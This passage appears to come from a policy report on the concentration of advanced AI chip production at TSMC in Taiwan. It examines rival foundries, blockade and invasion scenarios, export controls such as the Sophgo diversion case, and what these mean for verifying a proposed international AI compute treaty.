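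Taiwan's government also restricts which technology can leave. Officials first described a rule that TSMC's factories abroad must stay at least one generation behind its best process in Taiwan, but since late 2025 they have described a gap of two. The two-generation rule is hard to reconcile with TSMC's plan to produce 2 nm chips in Arizona before 2030. TSMC describes A14, a process due in Taiwan in 2028, as one full node beyond 2 nm, so Arizona would be only one generation behind. Either the government will have to define a generation loosely or the Arizona schedule will slip.

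### Terafab and a possible site in Texas

The forecasts for 2030 leave out Terafab, an AI chip complex that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas. The project could make those forecasts obsolete. Analysts at Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that matching Terafab's full scale would require tripling TSMC's effective capacity, according to Asianet Newsable.

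TSMC and Musk disagree about who would run Terafab. On 7 October Musk wrote that his companies would build and run the complex and that TSMC might sublease part of it, "but nothing more than that" (CNA, *Musk says TSMC won't run Terafab AI chip complex*). A week later Wei confirmed that talks were continuing but insisted that TSMC would have to run the fab. Intel is already a partner, and Terafab plans to use Intel's next process, 14A. Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* explained that sharing the site would be awkward because TSMC's processes need different equipment and contamination controls, and Intel would want to keep its technology away from TSMC's engineers. Terafab deserves little weight in a forecast for 2030 because it has no agreed operator and no published output.

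TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Texas. It told state officials that a property tax abatement would be a deciding factor, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

Terafab would also pose a problem for a treaty that tracks sales. A foundry invoices outside customers for the chips it makes. If Musk's companies made chips for their own data centres, there might be no sale to record, and inspectors would have to count the chips inside the factory.

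### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung is the rival with the most experience making chips for other companies. It is building a fab for 2 nm chips in Taylor, Texas, and in July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 processor. The main doubt is its yields, which Samsung does not publish. Korean press reports from around the beginning of 2026 put the yield of its 2 nm phone processor at 50–60%.

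That yield may be good enough for a phone chip, but an AI processor is far bigger. In the simple model of random defects, a process that yields 55% on a 100 mm² chip has about 0.6 defects per square centimetre, and the same process would yield less than 1% on a die the size of the H100's. The real yield should be much higher, because spare circuits would save many of the faulty dies and Samsung has had most of a year to improve. But Samsung would still have to cut its defect density severalfold before it could make such large dies at a reasonable cost.

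Intel has the political advantage. The US government acquired about a tenth of the company in 2025, and Intel put its most advanced process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona that October. So far it has used 18A mainly for its own processors. When an analyst asked Wei in July about American companies that were talking to both Intel and Samsung, he replied that choosing a foundry was not a simple purchase.

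Intel will probably take packaging work from TSMC before it takes much wafer production, because a customer can have TSMC make the dies and Intel package them. TSMC would then no longer know how many finished chips were made from its wafers.

Rapidus, a Japanese company that depends heavily on state funding, is much further behind. It produced trial 2 nm transistors in Hokkaido in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027, but it has never made chips in volume. It is unlikely to change Taiwan's share much before 2030.

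### China's own production

China's output of AI chips is small, but it matters more for a treaty than any of these companies' output. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI processors, the Ascend series, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, manufactures them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC uses the older 193 nm light and exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns. This method has let SMIC reach 7 nm and somewhat beyond, but it adds steps and chances for error. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Ascend yields had reached nearly 40%, twice the level of a year earlier.

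Huawei had also obtained dies from TSMC through an intermediary, so not all of the 132,000 H100-equivalents it sold in the last quarter of 2025 came from Chinese production. Memory also limits Chinese production, since Chinese companies are still learning to make high-bandwidth memory and had relied on stockpiled foreign memory.

Four quarters at that level would give 528,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the 33 million projected for the world in 2026. But the number of unmonitored chips is what matters, as Scher and colleagues warned. At full theoretical speed, 528,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run, in about half an hour. Counting every chip TSMC made could therefore still leave enough uncounted Chinese chips to break a treaty's central rule many times a day.

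China would overcome its main technical limit if it could build its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, factories would need many reliable machines, and ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to large-scale commercial production. China may need less time because it can copy a working design, but it seems unlikely to mass-produce chips with its own EUV machines before the early 2030s.

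### More sites for a treaty to cover

The move to Arizona makes one part of a treaty easier, because the United States could sign as a state and admit inspectors to the fabs on its soil without first settling Taiwan's legal status. As those fabs grow, Taipei will also have less power to hold up an agreement by withholding its cooperation. But if about 70% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below remains in Taiwan in 2030, a treaty that left out the island would still not cover most of the newest chips.

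Moving production out of Taiwan would give inspectors more places to watch. At present they could cover nearly all the world's AI processors from TSMC's sites in Taiwan and one fab in Phoenix. By 2030 they might also need teams in Kumamoto and Texas, and at the packaging plants of Amkor and Intel. Chips could be diverted during each transfer between these sites, and inspectors would have to reconcile the records for each one.

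SMIC's fabs would be the hardest to add to the count. Washington could hardly accept a count that covered its own companies' suppliers and left out China's, so Beijing would have to let foreign inspectors into factories it has good reason to keep secret. The inspectors could see which foreign machines and parts SMIC still depends on, and Washington could use that knowledge to tighten its export controls.

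## What conflict over Taiwan would do to chip supply and to a treaty

A conflict over Taiwan could stop most of the world's AI chip production within weeks, and a treaty that relied on inspectors in TSMC's fabs would probably lose those inspectors at about the same time. Such a conflict could begin without an invasion. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled five scenarios for the next five years and judged a further rise in tension the most likely. It considers a full blockade or a war unlikely for now, but expects the risk to increase as China's forces grow.

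### Pressure and military exercises

*Defending Taiwan* (Freymann, 2026) says Beijing would rather pressure Taiwan into submitting than fight for it. Beijing has sanctioned companies connected to Taiwan's ruling party (Brookings, 2026). Chinese companies also supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Although the Stimson Center notes that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, TSMC kept growing.

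Taiwan's energy supply gives Beijing more leverage. *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that China could make daily life difficult enough for Taipei to give in without a war. The fabs would probably keep running under this kind of pressure, though at a higher cost.

China also rehearses harsher measures. In December 2025, Chinese forces practised blockading Taiwan's main ports in an exercise named Justice Mission 2025, less than two weeks after Washington announced an $11.1 billion arms sale to the island (The Irish Times, *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports*, 2025). The plan included a coast guard cordon across both ends of the Taiwan Strait and around the island's east side (The Maritime Executive, *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan*, 2025).

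China held a larger exercise in early November 2026, this time without announcing it. An anonymous Taiwanese security official said China had massed more than 100 vessels and simulated attacks on Taiwan's cities, according to The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*. The official had an interest in stressing the threat, and Beijing called its aircraft carrier's activities routine. Even so, frequent exercises make a surprise blockade easier, because the ships practising one are already in position.

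### How a blockade would stop the fabs

A quarantine would be milder than a blockade, which is an act of war. Chinese coast guard ships would stop and inspect cargo in the name of customs law and could let much of it through. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at *Report Launch* (2025), an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, that Beijing could present a quarantine as a domestic matter. The pretext could be an alleged breach of Chinese law on making or exporting chips.

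Bloomberg Economics expects China would also require aircraft to declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. This could matter more to TSMC than the checks at sea, because chips are light and valuable and usually travel by air. Beijing could try to let phone chips through while holding back Nvidia's.

A full blockade would threaten the fabs mainly through their electricity supply. Taiwan imported 95% of its energy in 2025 and generated nearly 48% of its electricity from natural gas, but keeps only about 11 days' worth of gas, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*. TSMC uses almost a tenth of the island's electricity.

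The war in Iran tested this system in 2026. It closed the Strait of Hormuz to most ships and cut off gas from Qatar, which had supplied about a third of Taiwan's gas. The news site Arab48 reported in July that Taiwan avoided blackouts by buying replacement cargoes at high prices, helped by foreign reserves of almost $600 billion. Taiwan can outbid poorer countries for gas, but money would help much less in a blockade, when the problem would be getting tankers into port.

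Taiwan's government plans to raise gas storage to 24 days' consumption by 2027, an increase of less than two weeks. It also wants to restart a nuclear plant by 2028, which can provide only 5.5–6% of the island's electricity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lawmaker asks if Taiwan could restart nuclear plant amid Middle East war* (2026).

*Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham (CSIS, July 2025), is the most detailed public study of a blockade. The researchers ran 26 wargames set in 2028. In each weekly turn, they worked out which merchant ships were willing to sail, how many got through, and how much electricity Taiwan could generate from the fuel that arrived. In most games the researchers fixed in advance how far each side would escalate, but in five the players could decide.

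The researchers also calculated that if nothing got through, coal would run out in the ninth week and electricity would fall to 20% of its normal level, enough only for emergency services. All manufacturing, including chipmaking, would then stop, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). With larger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan could still have 80% of its electricity in the eighth week.

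After the gas ran out and before the coal did, Taiwan would have roughly half its normal electricity. The government could keep TSMC running by cutting off other users, but it would be burning coal that hospitals and waterworks would need later. So a complete blockade of an unprepared Taiwan would probably stop the fabs between the second and the ninth week.

A shortage of photoresist, spare parts or helium could stop the fabs sooner. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, and the Iran war had already made helium scarce by the spring. An orderly shutdown would do less harm than a sudden power cut, which ruins wafers mid-process. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company needed more than a month to restore normal output, even though suppliers and engineers could travel freely.

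The wargames with convoys ended very differently. In one, China attacked ships offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted merchant ships from Japan. Electricity fell to 35% of its peacetime level and recovered fully within the 20 weeks, but the defenders lost more than a hundred merchant ships and dozens of warships. In another, China also attacked Taiwan's grid and American air bases in Japan and Guam, and electricity met only 24% of demand. Even the successful defence would probably have interrupted chip production for weeks.

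In the five games where players could make their own choices, they were reluctant to escalate, but the two navies still fired on each other every time. The results depend on the games' assumptions and do not estimate how likely a blockade is, but they suggest that one would be hard to keep limited.

### An invasion

An invasion could stop the fabs in hours or days. TSMC's main sites are on Taiwan's densely populated west coast, close to ports and military targets. Their machines are so sensitive that a nearby explosion could spoil production without hitting a building. Bloomberg Economics also expects cyberattacks on power and water, cuts to undersea cables, and engineers staying away from work.

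CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes 24 wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing in most of them, but the United States usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and Taiwan was left without electricity or basic services. For at least the first year, a successful defence would disrupt chip supply about as much as a defeat.

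### What a crisis would cost

Bloomberg Economics' cost estimates, published in February 2026, combine the damage from chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets. To estimate the effect of shortages, its economists assume that a factory's output falls in proportion to its chip supply, because a car missing even one chip can't be sold. The table gives the estimated change in GDP in the first year.

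| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% | −40% (assumed) |
| Full blockade | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% | −12.5% |
| Higher tension | −0.2% | −0.6% | −0.2% | Not given |

The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion and the blockade, calculated the same way, about $5.9 trillion. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* cites a narrower estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that chip-using industries would lose about $1.6 trillion in a year-long blockade.

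Bloomberg Economics' figures may be too high because it assumes that the war and the blockade each last a year, while its own analysts expect both to end sooner. The figures could also be too low, because Bloomberg assumes that Taiwan has only 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, while Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Bloomberg may also underestimate the damage to stock markets, whose prices now depend heavily on AI. The estimates are best read as orders of magnitude.

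The world would lose nearly all of its supply of new AI chips. At the production rate projected for the end of 2026, each month without TSMC's fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan would mean close to 4 million fewer H100-equivalents. Buyers could not quickly make up the shortfall, because chips are much harder to stockpile or replace than oil, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026).

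### Whether China could use a captured fab

China probably could not use a captured fab to make the newest AI chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. ASML and TSMC can also switch off the EUV machines remotely, according to *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a 2024 Bloomberg report carried in the Bangkok Post. Even if the machines were left on, they would need regular servicing from ASML.

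In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in the US Army War College's journal that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs, to make an invasion less attractive. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that the threat would work, because China wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons and losing the fabs would not deter it. Taiwan would also be reluctant to wreck the centre of its own economy. If the United States recommended the plan, Taiwanese leaders might conclude that American forces were not coming.

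Yadav and Reason find quiet sabotage of key machines more credible as a last resort. They are less hopeful about evacuating engineers, since someone would have to decide in advance which of them were irreplaceable. They also doubt that other countries would keep up sanctions that hurt their own economies. That doubt matters because the argument that a fab would be unusable assumes that ASML and the Japanese chemical companies would refuse to supply it for years.

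A disabled fab would still have some value to Beijing. The reported switch covers only EUV machines, and SMIC's engineers already make 7 nm chips with the older kind, which TSMC has in large numbers. China might restart some production on those machines if enough local staff cooperated. Its engineers could also learn from taking the EUV machines apart. Even limited production in a captured fab would be a serious problem for a treaty, because inspectors would have little chance of getting in.

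### The silicon shield

In one version of the "silicon shield" argument, Beijing refrains from attacking Taiwan because a war would cut off chips that its own factories need. In the other, the United States and its allies would defend Taiwan because they need the chips too. A Brookings (2026) essay lists Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips among the main reasons the island's security matters to the United States.

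The economic estimates partly support the first version. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to cut China's GDP by almost three times the percentage it would cut America's, largely because Chinese factories put so many chips into phones, computers and cars. But China threatened Taiwan with force long before TSMC was founded in 1987 and did not invade then either, so the lack of an invasion since is weak evidence that chips prevented one. American military power and the difficulty of crossing the strait may explain it just as well.

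Export controls have also weakened the shield. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that China has less reason to protect the supply of advanced AI chips now that Washington stops it from buying them. China still needs Taiwan's other chips, which gives it some reason for restraint, but that reason will weaken as Chinese foundries improve.

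Moving fabs to America could weaken the second version by making Washington less dependent on Taiwan. The Stimson Center sees a possible opposite effect, because joint investment in AI ties the two economies more closely. That seems plausible while Taiwan still makes most of the chips, but that condition gives Taipei a reason to worry about the years after 2030.

A treaty that capped the output of AI chips would probably weaken, but not remove, the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. Most advanced wafers go into phones and computers, which would still depend on Taiwan. But AI now takes more than half of TSMC's 3 nm output, so a cap would reduce Washington's interest in protecting Taiwan, and Taipei could reasonably ask for something in return. The cap would also give Beijing less reason to attack Taiwan to slow American AI, because the treaty would already be slowing it.

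### Whether the AI race makes an attack likelier

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick make the most direct case that AI could give Beijing a motive to move against Taiwan. American AI companies depend on Taiwanese chips far more than Chinese companies do, so stopping TSMC would slow the United States, which leads in AI, more than it would slow China. That effect will shrink as TSMC's foreign fabs grow, which gives Beijing a reason to act early if it believes the United States is about to build a decisive AI system. They stress that politics would still matter most, and that a fragile economy and a largely untested army give Xi good reasons to wait.

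*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further and argues that an invasion could turn the West's advantage in AI chips into a decisive Chinese one. This seems too strong, because it overlooks the chips that companies already have. If the recent growth in Epoch AI's figures continues, companies will have bought about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and American companies own most of them. Even at ten times Huawei's rate of sales in late 2025, China would need a decade to match that stock. The gap would narrow faster than this suggests, because old chips wear out and better algorithms make small stocks more useful, but hardly fast enough for China to win an AI race that was already nearly over.

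Beijing may also doubt that the race is nearly over. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The institute also expects China to follow American progress closely, partly through spying, so this scepticism could disappear quickly after a breakthrough.

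Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give a better account of the danger in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that either power would start a war just to stop the other's AI programme, because both have nuclear weapons and leaders tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction. They make an exception for a rival whose AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. But they argue that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, however the crisis started, because leaders who thought AI was about to shift the balance of power would find it harder to back down.

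Beijing might also use pressure to get chips for itself instead of denying them to others. An online essay, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, suggests that China could impose a blockade or seize outlying islands, then accept a settlement that loosened export controls or gave it access to TSMC's technology. China would then avoid having to run a captured fab, but this would work only if Washington undervalued what it was giving away.

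China's need for chips discourages it from using force against Taiwan, but this restraint is becoming weaker. AI gives China another motive to use force, though still a weaker one than its political motives. The pressure to act before TSMC moves abroad is also modest if about 70% of the company's newest capacity will still be in Taiwan in 2030. Xi's speech on Taiwan in November 2026 urged peaceful reunification and did not mention force, which is at least consistent with him believing he has time.

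### A treaty during a crisis

An AI treaty would be most fragile in a Taiwan crisis because the two states that ran it would be on opposite sides. Under the MIRI draft, either of them could then refuse to approve training runs and veto the treaty body's decisions. Scher and colleagues also want Taiwan to accept routine inspections, and special inspections in response to suspicions. During a blockade, few governments would leave inspectors in a fab, and Taipei would not want Chinese inspectors there.

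Iran is a recent example of what happens when inspectors leave. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which withdrew its inspectors in early July. The agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium that Iran had before the attacks.

Chips would be easier to lose track of because there are so many of them. At 2026 rates, with ten weeks between finished wafer and sale, roughly 6 million H100-equivalents are in transit or in packaging at any time. If 1% of them disappeared in a crisis, the missing chips would be enough for more than 3,700 clusters above the draft's threshold. After a missile strike on a packaging plant, inspectors might never be able to certify which chips had been destroyed and which had been stolen.

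A halt at TSMC would stop most new chips from entering circulation, but the treaty would still have to control the chips already sold. Those 53 million H100-equivalents, running together at full speed, could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run, in about 20 seconds. Scarcity would make each of these chips more valuable and smuggling them more profitable.

Both powers would then have reasons to leave the treaty. Washington would see SMIC still producing chips after the American supply had stopped, and Beijing would fear that the United States might use its much larger stock of chips without limits. Arms control treaties often let a party withdraw when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and Taiwan's coal would run out in less time than that.

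The treaty could give China a pretext for a crisis over Taiwan. If Taiwan's fabs had obligations under it, China could accuse them of secret production and send its coast guard to inspect cargo. The drafters could make this harder by stating that only the treaty body may investigate a suspected breach in Taiwan. They could also require TSMC to send copies of its production records abroad every day, so that inspectors who had to leave would at least know how many chips had been made by then.

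## The export controls that already bind TSMC

American export law already determines which Chinese companies may buy TSMC's advanced chips, and in 2020 TSMC gave up its second-largest customer to comply. Because this law applies to the company directly, it might seem to offer a way to control the fabs without asking Taiwan to join a treaty.

### How American law reaches a fab in Taiwan

Export controls usually apply to goods that leave a country. The US foreign direct product rule also covers some goods that companies make abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, enforces it. For a chip from TSMC, the rule works in four steps:

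1. TSMC makes the chip with American equipment or software, as every advanced fab does.
2. The chip therefore falls under US jurisdiction, even if it never enters the United States.
3. If the rule covers that type of chip or that buyer, the seller needs a licence from BIS, which can refuse.
4. A company that ships without a licence risks a fine of up to twice the value of the sale, criminal prosecution and the loss of access to American goods.

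Losing access to American parts and service would hurt TSMC most, because it could not maintain its fabs without them. Fabs everywhere use American equipment, so the rule covers nearly all AI chips in practice, as World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, explained in February 2026.

BIS imposes heavy penalties. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials $252.5 million for sending equipment to SMIC, the Chinese foundry, without a licence. The company had partly built the machines in Massachusetts and finished them in South Korea, and it assumed that this made them non-American for legal purposes, but BIS disagreed. The fine was about twice the value of the equipment, which was about $126 million according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban, suspended on condition that Applied Materials pays the fine and completes two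 audits. The case fell under a different part of the regulations because BIS considered the machines American, but TSMC would face the same kinds of penalty.

The foreign direct product rule can cut a company off from TSMC, as it did to Huawei in 2020. Washington had put Huawei on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers, in May 2019, but TSMC kept supplying it. At the time, the restrictions applied to TSMC's chips only if American content made up more than 25% of their value, and TSMC calculated that its chips were below that threshold. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign fabs made with American tools. TSMC accepted no new orders from Huawei after the announcement and stopped shipping to it by the deadline in mid-September. In August BIS extended the rule again to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could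 not buy those instead.

Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, second only to Apple. Taiwanese law did not require TSMC to give up that income. Taiwan did not blacklist Huawei until June 2025, almost five years after TSMC stopped supplying it.

### The Sophgo case

Huawei then got TSMC's dies through another company. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain, was not on the Entity List when it ordered 7 nm dies from TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC matched it to Sophgo's order, stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

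Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two such dies and is about 80% as fast as an H100. If packaging ruined a quarter of the dies, the rest would provide roughly 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei would sell in a year at its late 2025 rate.

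In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nm or below to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. According to the Dutch technology site Tweakers, Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. SemiAnalysis valued the wafers at about $500 million, so a $1 billion fine would be about twice the value of the sale. The US government does not appear to have announced a fine since.

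TSMC's own checks failed even though it knew who had placed the order and exactly what the design looked like. It had reason to be suspicious, because it had made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019 and Sophgo was now ordering a large AI die. An analyst told Reuters that the risk of such a chip reaching a company like Huawei had been too high. But TSMC had little commercial reason to investigate, since $500 million is less than 1% of its yearly revenue. Once the dies had left the fab, TSMC could not see where they went. It said in its annual report for 2024 that its position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final users of its chips.

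In *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, Taiwanese law professor Ching-Fu Lin cites the case as an example of the limits of self-policing. The discovery of the diversion supports him, since TSMC found out only because an outside company bought a finished processor and opened it. By then, TSMC had made millions of dies. A treaty would need inspectors who could follow dies beyond the foundry and compare finished products with production records.

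### The rule on foundries' customers

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS trusts the designer. Otherwise, the foundry or a BIS-approved packaging company must confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also vet less established designers and report sales to them.

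The limit of 30 billion transistors separates most phone chips from AI chips. The processor in the iPhone 15 Pro has 19 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. A foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the silicon by the transistor density of the process. At the H100's density of about 98 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up about 305 mm². This method suits a treaty well because an inspector could measure the area without trusting the customer's description of the chip. The packaging company has to take part because a customer could otherwise order several small dies and have someone else join them.

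A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), it stops designers that are based in China or certain other countries, or have parent companies there, from overcoming the presumption unless BIS has approved or authorised them. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Taiwan's economics ministry said the American customers who order the chips would apply for these licences, not the Taiwanese manufacturers, according to UDN's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026).

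TSMC seems to have reacted within days. It told affected Chinese customers to pause orders at 16 nm and below unless they had an American licence, according to a Reuters report relayed by UDN. Some could still order chips at 28 nm and 40 nm, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC's only comment on the report was that it would follow the new rules. Nikkei Asia's sources said TSMC had also held some shipments to designers outside China while it checked compliance.

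The limits of the controls are open to dispute. In February 2026 TechInsights identified a TSMC die in the S60, an AI chip from the Chinese company Enflame, and provisionally classed it as a controlled product. TSMC replied that the chip's technical features did not meet the definition. TechInsights changed the classification to "to be determined", then removed it, and said that its analysis was unfinished. The case shows that outsiders may be able to prove who made a die but not whether its sale was legal. According to Chinese newspapers, the chip dates from 2024, before the foundry rule, so the case is not evidence that the rule has failed.

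### Taiwan's own export law

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act lets the economics ministry list strategic high-tech goods that companies need a permit to export to certain places, including China. The list for China has only 12 types of chipmaking equipment, compared with more than 10,000 items for other restricted areas, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in July 2026. The China list does not include AI chips. Lin told a legislative hearing in November that Taiwan has no equivalent of 3A090, the American control code for AI chips, according to UDN.

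The ministry keeps a separate blacklist of foreign buyers. It added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, and Taiwanese companies now need government permission to do business with them, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The listing would not have stopped the Sophgo order by itself, because Sophgo was the named customer.

Sending AI chips to other Chinese buyers without permission is not yet a crime in Taiwan. When the authorities made their first known arrests of suspected AI chip smugglers in May 2026, they therefore had to accuse the suspects of falsifying documents. Investigators believed that at least one batch of servers had reached Hong Kong through Japan, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Prosecutors in Keelung have also charged eight people over AI servers from the American company Super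 Micro, the public broadcaster PTS reported.

Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said on 12 October that the government would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its controlled list, which would make it a crime to ship them to China without permission. He gave no starting date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Lawmakers from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) have proposed a stricter bill that would write the controls into the act and explicitly cover shipments through third countries. The table compares the present law with both proposals. Its penalty figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* and UDN.

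| | Present law | Ministry's plan | DPP lawmakers' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods controlled for China | 12 types of chipmaking equipment | Adds advanced chips and AI servers | Adds specified chips, wafer materials, parts and equipment |
| Longest prison term for smuggling AI chips | None | 5 years | 10 years |
| Largest fine for smuggling AI chips | None | About $92,500 | About $310,000 |

Neither proposal is in force. In early December the ministry said it was still studying how to widen the controls and discussing them with companies, according to NOWnews. The present act already lets the ministry add goods by public notice, so it could act without waiting for the lawmakers. Several experts at the November hearing preferred public notice because it is more flexible.

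The fines look too small to deter a large smuggler. Lin pointed out that the Super Micro case involved a buyer who had ordered about $2.5 billion of servers, and proposed linking fines to the value of the goods. Enforcement would also be difficult. UDN reported that lawyers at the hearing said Taiwanese companies, many of them small, can hardly trace where their customers send chips. TSMC sent three representatives, who did not speak.

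### The commitments in the trade agreement

The planned controls are part of a bargain with Washington. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which the two sides signed on 12 February 2026 as a companion to January's trade deal, commits Taiwan to closer alignment with American export policy. Its formal parties are AIT and TECRO, the two sides' unofficial embassies, and it refers to Taiwan as a "Separate Customs Territory", the name Taiwan uses in the World Trade Organization. The United States thus obtained detailed commitments on chips without recognising Taiwan as a state.

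According to Lin's article, Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to take extra measures to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching "covered nations" (China, Russia, North Korea and Iran). Taiwan must also align its rules with the foreign direct product rule for semiconductors and extend its controls to intangible technology such as designs and know-how. The ministry plans to begin with advanced chips and computing products and leave machine tools until later, according to UDN.

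Lin sees this as an improvement on the old arrangement, which relied too heavily on one company obeying a foreign government. Under the agreement, Taipei would share responsibility for enforcement, and Taiwanese prosecutors could bring cases that now depend on other charges or on action by Washington.

The agreement's future is uncertain. Taiwan's legislature, where opposition parties hold the majority, has to approve it, as the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026) explains. There is no public sign that it has. In February, the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis of the original tariffs. Washington is replacing them under another law, with hearings due to begin in late January 2027, according to NOWnews' *快訊／美國產能過剩301調查出爐！行政院：維持最低稅率15%不疊加* (2026). Even after the agreement enters into force, either side could leave with six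 months' notice.

### Beijing's objections

Beijing presents these controls as Taiwanese submission to the United States. When Taipei blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused the DPP of "kneeling" to Washington and said this would ruin Taiwan's interests. A month later, in July 2025, China banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to eight Taiwanese entities. When news of the wider controls came out in June 2026, *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted a Chinese trade expert who predicted catastrophe for Taiwan's chip industry.

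The warning about Taiwan's industry is not very convincing. Customers in mainland China provided 7% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, about half the share that Huawei alone provided in 2019, and TSMC can't meet demand from its other customers. The complaint about American influence is stronger. The trade agreement names China as a target, and Kung himself said the agreement would make some of Taiwan's controls correspond to American ones.

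Beijing can also point to a case in which Taipei used chip exports for its own diplomatic purposes. In 2025 Taiwan restricted AI chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of its unofficial embassy. It reversed the decision two days later, but other governments might reasonably ask for assurance that Taipei would not use a treaty's controls in the same way.

### Why export controls cannot replace a treaty commitment

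American export law binds TSMC very effectively. It doesn't require a decision about Taiwan's status or consent from Beijing, and TSMC has usually complied quickly, even at a high cost. But the law is meant to keep advanced chips away from China and a few other countries, while a treaty of the kind MIRI proposes would limit AI everywhere. Export law does not restrict imports into the United States, so the American companies that own most of the world's AI chips can keep expanding their data centres at home. Washington would need a different law to limit those data centres.

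American policy towards China is also unstable, even within one administration. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed them again. That December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the export of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number that Nvidia and AMD had applied for, according to congressional documents cited by UDN. The approved chips were not necessarily shipped, but Washington alone can decide whether to allow exports on this scale.

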